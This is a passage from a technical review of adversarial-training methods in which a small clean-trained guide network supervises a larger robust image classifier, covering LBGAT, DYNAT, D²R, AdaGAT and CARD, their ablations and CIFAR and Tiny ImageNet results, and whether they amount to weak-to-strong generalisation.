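Cui and colleagues believe that the guide passes on sensible relations between classes. A clean-trained model may mistake a dog for a cat, which is understandable because some dogs look like cats. An attacker can push an adversarially trained model into much stranger mistakes, such as classifying a dog as a truck with high confidence. The guide's logits should make these stranger mistakes less likely.

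A numerical example shows how this could work. Suppose that the guide gives a clean photograph of a dog the logits 2 for cat, 3 for dog and −2 for truck. Consider two ways in which the target might get the attacked version wrong:

| Target's logits (cat, dog, truck) | Answer | Cross-entropy with true label | Squared error from guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, −2) | cat | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| (−2, 2, 3) | truck | 1.32 | 14 |

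Judged by the true label, the two mistakes are equally bad, because the target gives "dog" the same probability in both. But the squared error is 21 times as large for the truck mistake as for the other.

Cui and colleagues offer indirect evidence for this explanation. They plotted the logits of clean and attacked images from 5 and then 20 random CIFAR-100 classes, and found the classes better separated with LBGAT than with TRADES. The gains are also larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which fits the explanation because 100 classes include many more similar pairs. But CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class, so extra information of any kind could help more there. A more direct test would count how many attacked images end up in each wrong class.

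Mi and colleagues measured class structure with a "topology score". They took each test image's features from the layer before the logits, found the 30 training images with the most similar features, and predicted the test image's class from theirs. The score is the share of correct predictions. On CIFAR-100, adding LBGAT to TRADES raised the score from 52.57% to 61.06% for clean images and from 32.17% to 37.52% for attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the score by one point for clean images and raised it by one point for attacked ones.

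The score seems to give the explanation only weak support on CIFAR-100, because it adds little to the ordinary accuracy figures. It ranks the models much as accuracy does, and the LBGAT model that scored 61.06% has a clean accuracy of 60.43%. The score also can't be used to tell whether better relations between classes caused the improvement or only accompanied it.

### What happens when parts of the method change

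Cui and colleagues changed the target's loss in two ways, on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0$:

| Target's loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error from the guide's logits | 88.22% | 57.55% |
| The same, plus cross-entropy with the true label | 88.35% | 55.50% |
| KL divergence in place of squared error | 88.00% | 56.10% |

Surprisingly, adding the true labels makes the target worse. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the target needs to inherit the guide's boundary between classes undisturbed. The two losses do conflict. If the target matched the guide's logits of (2, 1, −1) exactly, the squared error and its gradient would be zero, but the cross-entropy would still push the cat logit up and the other two down. Cross-entropy always falls as the gap between the true class and the rest widens, so it keeps pulling the target away from the relations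 between classes that the guide provides.

The KL result also fits this explanation. KL(guide ‖ target) pushes each of the target's logits by the difference between the two models' probabilities for that class. In the worked step above, the pushes would be +0.36 for cat, −0.31 for dog and only −0.04 for truck, whereas squared error gives +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. KL therefore barely moves the logits of classes to which both models give low probability. With 100 classes, that is most of them, so much of what the guide has learned about how classes relate would hardly affect the target.

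Cui, Tian and colleagues later proved in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) that KL is equivalent to a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy with soft labels. Switching to KL may therefore bring back some of the conflict that the true labels caused, although the guide's soft labels are milder.

Neither ablation is conclusive. The differences are 1.5 and 2 points under PGD-20, and on the same dataset LBGAT's lead over TRADES fell from 0.94 to 0.22 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD.

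A third experiment did use AutoAttack. The guide and target shared their convolution weights, which make up most of each network, but had separate batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values inside a network using their average and spread, which differ between clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 0$, sharing lowered robust accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02% and clean accuracy from 70.03% to 64.89%. With $\alpha = 6$, robust accuracy fell from 29.34% to 27.26%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. So the guide seems to need its own weights. But sharing also forces the guide to have the same architecture as the target, so the experiment changed the guide's size too.

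### Features that adversarial training misses

In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) propose instead that the guide helps the target learn features that adversarial training tends to skip. Suppose that 60% of car photographs show both wheels and headlights, 20% only wheels and 20% only headlights. A network that already recognises wheels can get the last group right only by learning headlights too. This has no downside in ordinary training, but under attack, the newly learned feature is easy to exploit in every photograph that contains headlights.

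With Zhou and Pei's illustrative values, learning headlights raises the probability of "car" under attack from 0 to 0.20 in the headlights-only photographs, but lowers it from 0.52 to 0.21 in the photographs with both features. The second group is three times as large, so adversarial training does better, at least at first, by ignoring headlights.

A guide trained on clean images has learned both features. The true label for a headlights-only photograph is also "car", so if this explanation is right, the guide must provide information beyond the label. Its logit for "car" might be higher when both features are present, and the target can match that only by using both.

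Zhou and Pei add that a clean model's outputs may be too hard for a small network to reproduce under attack. They tested five methods with clean-trained teachers on two targets. Under PGD, all five were more robust than plain adversarial training with WRN-34-10 but less robust with ResNet-18. LBGAT raised the large network's robust accuracy from 56.83% to 59.64% but lowered the small one's from 51.71% to 45.80%, and it also lowered the small network's clean accuracy by six points. A second comparison in the same paper gives LBGAT 49.57% robust accuracy on ResNet-18, so how much robustness it lost is uncertain. On this evidence, the guide's benefit depends on the target being large enough to reproduce its outputs.

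## Later methods that train a guide and a target together

Zhenyu Liu's group at Newcastle University has published three methods that build on LBGAT. All three keep its basic arrangement, normally with a ResNet-18 as the guide and a WRN-34-10 as the target, but change the signal that passes between the two models. Two of them also change the attack.

### DYNAT: the guide's answer as a label

Liu, Duan and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, DYNAT, in *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They argue that earlier methods cause robust overfitting when they train on fixed true labels, and lower clean accuracy when they match a guide's logits or probabilities. Clean accuracy falls, in their view, because the target has to copy a whole set of outputs when its task is only to pick a class.

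DYNAT therefore keeps only the guide's top class, $\hat g(x)$, and uses it as the target's label:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(g(x), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'), \hat g(x)\big)$$

As before, $g$ is the guide, $f$ the target, $x$ a clean image and $x'$ its attacked version. The weight $\beta$ is 1 on CIFAR-10. The guide is often wrong at the start of training and nearly always right by the end, so the target's labels improve during training. Liu and colleagues call this "weak-to-strong", which here does not refer to the guide's size.

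A training step goes as follows:

1. Alter a batch of 128 images with an attack on the target.
2. Run the clean images through the guide and take the top class for each.
3. Update the guide using the true labels.
4. Update the target on the attacked images, using the guide's top classes as labels.

In the cat photograph example, the guide's logits are (2, 1, −1) and the target's logits under attack are (1, 1.5, −0.5). The guide predicts "cat", so gradient descent pushes the target's logits by +0.65 for cat, −0.57 for dog and −0.08 for truck, the same amounts as in plain adversarial training. If the guide had predicted "dog", the pushes would be −0.35, +0.43 and −0.08, which would reinforce the target's mistake.

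DYNAT's guide ends up as it would have if it had trained alone. A tiny change in the guide's logits almost never changes its top class, so the second term has no gradient with respect to the guide's weights. In LBGAT, by contrast, the squared error pulls the guide towards the target.

An optional step, which Liu and colleagues call inner optimisation, uses the guide's answer to build the attack as well. PGD then searches for the altered image that most raises $\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), \hat g(x))$. If the guide is right, this is the ordinary attack. If the guide mistakes the cat for a dog, PGD lowers the target's probability for "dog", which can help the target because some of that probability may go to "cat". Attacks therefore start weak and become stronger as the guide improves.

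Liu and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.17% | 55.08% | 51.69% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 54.66% | 52.20% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 58.13% | 53.90% |
| DYNAT | 89.16% | 51.78% | 49.20% |
| DYNAT with AWP | 90.27% | 54.49% | 52.10% |
| DYNAT with AWP and TRADES | 88.41% | 57.71% | 54.10% |
| The same, with DYNAT's own attack | 86.21% | 58.22% | 55.30% |

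Plain DYNAT has higher clean accuracy than LBGAT but is 3 points less robust under AutoAttack. It is also less robust than plain adversarial training. This fits Cui and colleagues' view that much of the guide's value lies in how its logits relate the classes to one another, since DYNAT discards that information.

Most of DYNAT's rise in robust accuracy from 49.20% to 55.30% comes from two existing methods, AWP (2.9 points) and TRADES (2.0 points). DYNAT's own attack adds 1.2 points but lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points. AWP and TRADES together had already reached 56.17% in 2020 without a guide, so the 55.30% is not evidence that the guide makes the target more robust.

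On CIFAR-100, the full combination beats AWP by 0.84 points and LBGAT by 0.37 under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 1.5 to 1.8 points lower. Liu and colleagues also added DYNAT to GAIRAT, a method that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 40.30% to 42.60%, still far below that of plain adversarial training.

Several runs from different random starting weights would make differences this small easier to judge. Liu and colleagues say they ruled out randomness because repeated runs with the same parameters gave identical results. But this only shows that the code is deterministic, and another random start could still give a different accuracy.

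### Whether changing labels prevent robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that robust overfitting begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. An ordinary ResNet-18 can fit nearly all of CIFAR-10's training images, and it has usually learned most of them by then. If the guide classifies 99% of the training images correctly, 49,500 of the 50,000 labels it gives the target are correct. On those images, DYNAT trains the target in the same way as plain adversarial training, which overfits. Liu and colleagues themselves say that the dynamic labels come to approximate the true ones.

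The early, less accurate labels might still have a lasting effect on the target's weights. Liu and colleagues do not show that robust overfitting went away. They tracked the target's clean accuracy, not its accuracy under attack, over 100 passes through the data and found that it followed the same course as LBGAT's but at a higher level.

*Soften to Defend* (2024) suggests that noisy hard labels (a single class with no probabilities) contribute to robust overfitting. It replaces them with softer labels, which is the opposite of DYNAT's approach.

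Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the overfitting to training images that a given network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds. All 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images, even at the point in training where each was most robust. The number was 1,559 for WRN-34-10, a larger network, so a larger network can learn many of the images that a smaller one can't.

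In their analysis of a two-layer network, the student can match a teacher that is confident about such images only by memorising random noise in them. An attacker can then exploit the memorised noise on new images. The analysis also shows that a very confident teacher's probabilities have almost the same effect on training as hard labels.

Lee and Chung then compared two robust teachers, using five distillation methods with each. They measured the teachers' uncertainty on the unlearnable images as entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely. One teacher had an entropy of 0.059, and its students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points between its peak and the end of training. The other had an entropy of 1.882, and its students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 0.53 points.

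DYNAT's labels always have zero entropy, so by this account they should do little to prevent overfitting. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two teachers differed in more than their confidence, and both were robust, unlike DYNAT's guide. DYNAT's robust accuracy at each stage of training would show whether its labels prevent overfitting.

If the labels are nearly the true ones, the guide also can't easily explain why DYNAT's clean accuracy is four points higher than plain adversarial training's. The cause may be a weaker attack during training, which tends to raise clean accuracy and lower robustness. The published algorithm doesn't specify which attack plain DYNAT uses. In tests by Cui and colleagues, TRADES with $\beta = 1$ gave results very similar to DYNAT's without a guide, with 88.64% clean accuracy and 48.11% under AutoAttack.

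### D²R: a longer loss and a shared attack

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *D2R*, went back to using the guide's full output. Their complaint about LBGAT is that squared error alone guides the target too imprecisely, and that the attack ignores the guide. Their loss has four terms:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(x), y\big) + \mathrm{MSE}\big(g(x), f(x')\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x) \,\|\, f(x')\big) + \beta\,\Big|\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, g(x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(g(x) \,\|\, f(x)\big)\Big|$$

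The first two terms come from LBGAT. The third also compares the guide's clean output with the target's attacked output, but uses probabilities instead of logits. The fourth compares the two models on the same clean image. On CIFAR-10, the weights are $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = 20$.

Each step begins with what they call collaborative adversarial generation, a PGD attack that raises the following quantity instead of the cross-entropy:

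$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x') \,\|\, g(x)\big)$$

The guide then processes the clean images, the target processes both the clean and the attacked ones, and the four terms update the two models.

The guide's only role in the attack is to supply the output that the attack pushes the target away from, as the true label does in ordinary PGD. The guide receives only the clean image, so its output stays fixed while the pixels change, and the gradient comes entirely from the target.

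The third term dominates the loss when $\alpha = 30$. For the cat photograph, the squared error is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.264, which the weight turns into 7.9. The terms push the logits as follows (leaving out the fourth, which depends on the target's clean output):

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: squared error | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Target: KL term | +10.72 | −9.44 | −1.28 |
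| Guide: squared error | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Guide: KL term | −9.35 | +8.24 | +1.11 |
| Guide: cross-entropy | +0.29 | −0.26 | −0.04 |

Cui and colleagues had found that replacing squared error with KL gave slightly worse results, whereas D²R adds KL with a large weight.

If the KL term updates both models, as the printed formula implies, it pulls the guide towards the target's mistake about 30 times as hard as the true label pulls it back. This should make the guide less accurate on clean images, but Liu and colleagues report that it became more accurate, and the target more robust, when they combined KL with squared error. They may have used a smaller $\alpha$ in that experiment, or their code may stop the KL term from updating the guide.

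### The clean-output term

Liu and colleagues intend the fourth term to bring the two models' outputs on clean images together. But it compares two KL divergences with each other, and these can be equal when the models disagree completely. Suppose there are two classes, the guide's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and the target's are (0.1, 0.9). Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, g) = 0.1 \log \tfrac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9 \log \tfrac{0.9}{0.1} = 0.8 \log 9 = 1.76$$

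The divergence in the other direction is also 1.76, so the difference is zero and the term adds nothing to the loss.

The term can even penalise agreement more than disagreement. If the guide gives (0.9, 0.1) and the target (0.6, 0.4), both choose the first class. The two divergences are 0.311 and 0.226, so the term is their difference, 0.085, or 1.7 after multiplying by $\beta = 20$. Adding the divergences would avoid the problem, since the sum is zero only when the outputs match. For the opposite predictions, the sum would be 3.52.

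The paper's explanation doesn't match the formula either. Both models appear in both divergences, so the absolute value generally changes both models' outputs, whatever the sign of the difference. Liu and colleagues say that a positive difference changes only the target's output and a negative one only the guide's. The second and third terms probably contribute most to bringing the models together. They pull the target's output on attacked images towards the guide's output on clean ones, and the target's output on clean images is likely to follow.

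### What each part of D²R adds

The results on CIFAR-10 with different weights support this reading:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Shared attack | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | 88.14% | 54.17% | 51.69% |
| 0 | 1 | no | 88.35% | 54.28% | 52.80% |
| 20 | 1 | no | 86.48% | 56.23% | 53.52% |
| 30 | 1 | no | 85.87% | 56.83% | 53.87% |
| 30 | 20 | no | 86.00% | 56.88% | 54.04% |
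| 30 | 20 | yes | 85.68% | 57.22% | 54.65% |

Multiplying the weight of the clean-output term by 20 adds only 0.17 points under AutoAttack and 0.13 points of clean accuracy. The shared attack adds 0.61 points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 0.32 points. The KL term has the largest effect. With $\beta$ at 1, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 30 adds 1.07 points under AutoAttack but lowers clean accuracy by 2.48 points. Liu and colleagues write that clean accuracy rises with $\alpha$, but in their measurements it falls.

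The full method is 2.42 points more robust than their LBGAT baseline under AutoAttack and 2.54 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, D²R has therefore mostly exchanged one kind of accuracy for the other. (They quote a gain of only 1.81 points under AutoAttack, which is the figure for the version without the shared attack.)

The results on the other datasets are more favourable, because clean accuracy did not fall:

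| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT | 60.64% | 34.62% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | D²R with shared attack | 61.72% | 35.01% | 29.61% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LBGAT | 49.11% | 24.41% | 18.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet | D²R with shared attack | 49.47% | 24.96% | 19.51% |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is only 0.28 points under AutoAttack. The paper's text gives a gain of 2.47 points under PGD-50, but the measured accuracies differ by 0.39 points. For these two datasets, Liu and colleagues also lowered $\lambda$ to 0.1, which reduces the true labels' influence on the guide.

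### AdaGAT: pulling the guide harder

In AdaGAT, Liu and colleagues build on their finding that a guide helps more when it adjusts to the target, even if adjusting makes the guide less accurate. They argue that because LBGAT pulls equally on both models, the guide becomes too accurate too quickly, so they add a second pull that acts only on the guide.

Write $M$ for the squared error $\mathrm{MSE}(f(x'), g(x))$, and $\bar M$ for the same quantity with the target's output treated as a fixed number. The two models then have different losses:

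$$\text{guide: } \mathrm{CE}\big(g(x), y\big) + M + \lambda \bar M \qquad\qquad \text{target: } M$$

For the guide, $\bar M$ has the same gradient as $M$, so the total gradient is

$$\nabla_g \mathrm{CE} + (1 + \lambda)\,\nabla_g M$$

The target's gradient is still $\nabla_f M$, as in LBGAT. Liu and colleagues chose $\lambda = 2.5$, which makes the guide's gradient from the squared error 3.5 times as large as before.

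The training step is otherwise the same as in LBGAT. For the cat photograph, if gradient descent could move the logits directly with a step size of 0.1, the result would be:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, before | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.35 |
| Target, after (either method) | 1.07 | 1.47 | −0.53 | 0.37 |
| Guide, before | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.71 |
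| Guide, after LBGAT | 1.96 | 1.01 | −0.97 | 0.70 |
| Guide, after AdaGAT | 1.80 | 1.09 | −0.89 | 0.64 |

The target changes by the same amount in both methods, but in AdaGAT the guide moves further towards the target and assigns a lower probability to the correct class.

Apart from details such as weight decay, the squared-error version of AdaGAT amounts to LBGAT with a lower weight $\beta$ on the true labels and a guide that learns 3.5 times as fast. Dividing the gradient of AdaGAT's guide by 3.5 gives $0.29\,\nabla_g \mathrm{CE} + \nabla_g M$, which is LBGAT's gradient with $\beta$ at 0.29 instead of 1. Cui and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 1 throughout, and a comparison with a retuned LBGAT would show whether AdaGAT offers anything more.

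### The square-root version

A second version of AdaGAT replaces $\lambda \bar M$ with $\lambda\sqrt{\bar M}$. Liu and colleagues' reason is that squaring shrinks differences smaller than 1, which makes the loss insensitive once the two models are close. The root of a number below 1 is indeed larger than the number, but training depends on the gradient:

$$\nabla_g \sqrt{M} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}\,\nabla_g M$$

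The factor in front is greater than 1 only if $\sqrt{M} < 0.5$, which means $M < 0.25$. Above that, the root version pulls the guide less hard than the squared version. With $\lambda = 2.5$, the total pull on the guide compares with LBGAT's as follows:

| Squared error $M$ | Squared version | Root version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.25 | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |
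| 0.04 | 3.5 times | 7.3 times |

The extra pull from the root has the same total strength however far apart the two outputs are. Relative to the ordinary pull, it is therefore weak on images where the models differ a lot and strong where they nearly agree.

Both versions beat the LBGAT baseline:

| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
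| LBGAT | 54.66% | 52.23% | 30.77% | 27.16% |
| AdaGAT, squared | 56.52% | 53.59% | 31.59% | 27.69% |
| AdaGAT, root | 57.10% | 53.87% | 31.63% | 27.79% |

The root version does slightly better on these two datasets, but on Tiny ImageNet the squared version does better, scoring 9.25% under PGD-10 compared with 9.02% for the root version and 8.88% for LBGAT. Liu and colleagues suggest that shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels may have made those results fluctuate.

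The AdaGAT paper doesn't report the target's clean accuracy for any of these experiments. D²R gained robustness on CIFAR-10 but lost clean accuracy, so AdaGAT may have too.

### Whether a less accurate guide is better

Liu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 with the squared version. The row for $\lambda = 0$ is LBGAT:

| $\lambda$ | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.66% | 52.23% |
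| 1 | 55.15% | 52.50% |
| 2 | 56.40% | 53.71% |
| 2.5 | 56.52% | 53.59% |
| 3 | 55.97% | 53.49% |

They describe 2.5 as the best value under every attack, but 2 is better under AutoAttack. The difference is only 0.12 points, or 12 of the 10,000 test images, so it is safer to say that values from 2 to 3 work about equally well. They compared these values on test images, which slightly inflates the result for the chosen value.

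Robustness rises with $\lambda$ and then levels off or falls, as expected. A guide with a very large $\lambda$ would copy the target's outputs under attack and could teach it nothing about the true classes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a moderately less accurate guide makes the target more robust. But a stronger pull both lowers the guide's accuracy and brings its outputs closer to ones that the target can produce under attack. The closer outputs could be what makes the target more robust, and the loss of accuracy only a side effect. This would fit Zhou and Pei's suggestion that a clean model's outputs can be too hard for a target to reproduce, and the D²R result, in which the guide's accuracy and the target's robustness rose together. One could test this by making the guide less accurate in another way, such as by training it on fewer images, while leaving the pull unchanged.

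### Helper models with other jobs

In LAS-AT, a 2022 method, a second network learns how to attack the target during training, replacing a hand-designed attack. Liu and colleagues compared it with D²R on Tiny ImageNet, using a smaller target, PreActResNet-18. They report that D²R had higher clean accuracy (49.42% against 44.86%) but nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack (16.96% against 16.74%).

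HAT uses a normally trained model's outputs on clean images to correct the robust model's outputs on attacked ones. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) groups it with LBGAT. Multi-Guided Adversarial Training combines the weights of several models. One form of guidance keeps the models' decision boundaries different from one another, and another keeps them close to those of a clean model. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training via multi-guidance and historical memory enhancement*, report 55.48% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. They observed that weakly robust models resist attacks built against a fully trained robust one, so their method also averages in weights from earlier in training.

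Other researchers use two teachers. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) credits one such method, B-MTARD, with showing that complementary teachers can improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

### CARD: a student that improves its teacher

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, train the two models in turns. The method begins with ordinary adversarial distillation and then reverses the direction:

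1. Train a small student under a large robust teacher.
2. Freeze the student and train the teacher on the student's outputs for 20 passes through the data.
3. Freeze the teacher and train the same student for 30 more passes.

Write $s$ for the student and $t$ for the teacher. The loss in the second stage is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x) \,\|\, t(x')\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x^-) \,\|\, t(x)\big)$$

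Here $x'$ is the altered image on which the teacher's output differs most from the student's output on the clean image. The other altered image, $x^-$, is an "inverse" adversarial example, made by using PGD to lower the student's loss on the true label instead of raising it. The student is more often right on such images, so its outputs make better labels for the teacher.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student slightly improved a WRN-28-10 teacher that was larger and more robust. The second stage raised the teacher's accuracy against a ten-step attack from 58.32% to 59.10%, while its clean accuracy hardly changed, from 84.57% to 84.63%.

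The student's feedback is more accurate than the word "weak" implies. In the first term, the student classifies clean images and is right 84% of the time, while the teacher classifies attacked images and is right 58% of the time. In the second, the student is more than 96% accurate on the inverse examples, which contain information from the true labels.

However, training the teacher on true labels alone produced a less robust student than the full method. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues tried several signals for improving a WRN-34-10 teacher, then measured its ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack after the third stage. The student reached 28.19% with the full method and 23.64% when the teacher had trained on true labels.

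Li and colleagues also proved a condition under which the feedback does no harm. Suppose the student gives the true class a probability higher than any other by a margin $m$. If the KL divergence from the student's output to the teacher's is below $m^2/2$ after training, the teacher also picks the true class. For student probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the margin is 0.446 and the divergence must be below 0.099. The condition protects answers that the student gets right, but it doesn't guarantee that the teacher improves overall.

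Much of the student's final gain comes from the extra training. A MobileNet-V2 student on CIFAR-100 had 25.55% accuracy under AutoAttack after the first stage. Another 30 passes with the original teacher raised this to 26.15%, while 30 passes with the improved teacher raised it to 26.40%, so the improved teacher accounts for 0.25 of the 0.85-point gain.

Some related methods update the teacher while the student trains. PeerAiD trains a tutor network alongside the student, and CIARD uses one clean teacher and one robust teacher, and keeps updating the robust one. Li and colleagues tested a simultaneous version of CARD with the MobileNet-V2 student. It reached 56.93% clean accuracy and 26.30% under AutoAttack, compared with 58.24% and 26.40% for training the teacher first and then the student. The simultaneous version trained both models for 30 passes, while the sequential version trained the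 teacher for 20 and the student for 30, with different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the two together.

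## In what sense the guide is weaker, and how much it contributes

LBGAT's guide is smaller and less robust than its target, but more accurate on clean images. It is therefore a weak supervisor by some measures and a strong one by others. It also differs in several ways from the small language models that Burns and colleagues used as supervisors:

| | Small language model as supervisor | LBGAT's guide |
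|---|---|---|
| Size | Smaller than the student, often by orders of magnitude | About a quarter of the target's size |
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Usually lower than the trained student's | Higher than the target's |
| Robustness | Not part of the experiments | Probably close to none |
| Stage of training | Finished before the student starts | Starts from random weights together with the target |
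| True labels | Trains on them, but the student gets none | Trains on them and passes them on indirectly |
| Inputs it labels | New examples | The same images it trains on |
| What the student already knows | A lot, from pretraining | Nothing |

The guide labels images it has trained on, so by the end of training its top class is nearly always right, and the target has few mistakes to avoid copying. The target also starts from random weights, so it has no pretrained knowledge for the guide to draw out.

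Cui and colleagues don't report the guide's robust accuracy. They measured 0% for a large network trained only on clean images, and the guide is never given an attacked image, so it is reasonable to assume 0% for the guide too.

The guides in related methods are weak in other respects, or not weak at all. BGAT's guide is larger than the model it guides, and the labeller in robust self-training is the same size as its student. In DYNAT, "weak" describes the guide's labels early in training. Robust SuperAlignment is closest to the language-model experiments because its supervisor is smaller and less capable than its student, which gets no true labels.

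### Performance gap recovered, applied to LBGAT

PGR can be calculated for robust accuracy, with plain adversarial training on true labels as the ceiling. On CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, Cui and colleagues measured 57.55% for LBGAT's target and 52.87% for plain adversarial training. If the guide's robust accuracy is 0%,

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{57.55 - 0}{52.87 - 0} = 1.09$$

A value above 1 means that the target did better than the supposed ceiling, so true labels don't set a ceiling here. Plain adversarial training uses only correct labels, yet the network still fails on almost half of the attacked test images. The network is limited by how well its robustness carries over to new images, and a different training signal can improve that.

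The figure is weak evidence of how much the guide contributes, though. With a supervisor at 0%, PGR is the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling, so any training method that beats the ceiling scores above 1. TRADES, which has no guide and trains on true labels, reaches 56.61%, a "PGR" of 1.07.

The result also depends on how well the researchers trained the baseline. In the DYNAT paper, Liu and colleagues report 55.08% accuracy under PGD-20 for plain adversarial training and 54.66% for LBGAT, which gives a PGR of 0.99. Under AutoAttack, the accuracies are 51.69% and 52.20%, which gives a PGR of 1.01.

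PGR is not a meaningful measure on clean images. Suppose the guide scores 95%. The target scores 88.22%, and a large network with ordinary training scores 95.80%, so the PGR is −6.78/0.80, or about −8.5. It is negative because the target does worse than the guide, and it is large in magnitude because the guide scores almost as high as the large network.

### Whether this is weak-to-strong generalisation

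The name is defensible because a small model with no robustness supplies the training signal for a larger target model that ends up far more robust. Adding true labels to the target's loss made the target less robust, so the guide's logits seem to be useful in their own right.

But the guide only has to classify clean images, and it does that well. The target becomes robust by training on attacks built against the target itself, as in robust self-training. True labels are also available for every training image, whereas the language-model experiments were meant to test what happens without them. The target never becomes more accurate than the guide on clean images, which are the only images both models classify during training.

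On balance, LBGAT is better described as distillation from an accurate clean model, combined with adversarial training, than as weak-to-strong guidance. Its success is not evidence that people could supervise a model more capable than themselves.

### Whether a small guide helps

The researchers who developed these methods mostly don't claim that a small guide is better than a large one. Cui and colleagues describe their guide as "not necessarily large", and Liu and colleagues write in the DYNAT paper that a guide of any size would give good labels. In the D²R paper, Liu and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for using a small guide: it adapts during training, can support a target of any size, and saves having to train a large model first.

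The AdaGAT paper is an exception. Liu and colleagues write that the target is most robust with a ResNet-18 guide, but they give no side-by-side results for different guides. They also report the same five CIFAR-10 accuracies twice, once with a ResNet-18 guide and once with a WideResNet guide, so one of the descriptions must be wrong.

The DYNAT paper includes a test in which the two networks swap roles. Liu and colleagues added DYNAT, including its own attack, to GAIRAT, the method that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary:

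| Guide | Target | AutoAttack | PGD-20 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 | 40.30% → 42.60% | 59.54% → 60.20% | 86.30% → 87.25% |
| WRN-34-10 | ResNet-18 | 35.70% → 37.90% | 60.07% → 62.30% | 82.27% → 82.32% |

Under AutoAttack, the gain is 2.3 points with the small guide and 2.2 with the large one. Under PGD-20, it is 0.7 points with the small guide and 2.2 with the large one. Neither result suggests that the guide has to be small.

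The swap changes the target as well as the guide, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. DYNAT is also the method for which size should matter least, because it passes on only the guide's top class, and both networks classify nearly every training image correctly.

Liu and colleagues also used a large guide with MAIL, a successor to GAIRAT. A ResNet-18 trained with MAIL alone had 44.22% accuracy under AutoAttack. Labels from a WRN-34-10 raised this to 49.00%, and adding DYNAT's attack raised it to 49.90%. This gain, from a guide larger than the target, is more than twice as large as either gain in the swap. But MAIL was a low starting point, since TRADES gave the same network 48.10% without a guide.

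### Whether the guide has to learn

LBGAT's guide was smaller than BGAT's, and it also learned alongside the target. Cui and colleagues compared the two methods in several combinations, including with adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which pulls the target's own logits on clean and attacked images together. The accuracies are for PGD-20:

| Dataset | Combined with | No guide | BGAT (large, fixed guide) | LBGAT (small, learnable guide) |
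|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial training | 52.87% | 55.40% | 56.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALP | 54.59% | 55.74% | 57.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, $\alpha = 0$ | – | 56.75% | 57.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain adversarial training | 27.46% | 30.20% | 34.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | ALP | 28.94% | 31.27% | 35.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, $\alpha = 0$ | – | 28.70% | 33.01% |

LBGAT is ahead in every comparison, by 0.8 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 to 4.3 on CIFAR-100. The large fixed guide still helps by 1.2 to 2.7 points, so a guide can be useful even if it is large and stays fixed during training.

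In the D²R paper, Liu and colleagues compared two guides of the same size, a ResNet-18 trained in advance and a ResNet-18 that learned alongside the target. The target was more robust under PGD-20 with the guide that learned alongside it, though the paper shows this only in a graph for CIFAR-10, without exact numbers. The result agrees with the AdaGAT experiment in which the target became less robust when the squared error could not change the guide. LBGAT's advantage over BGAT therefore probably comes at least partly from the guide learning alongside the target, and may have nothing to do with size.

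### Two networks of equal size

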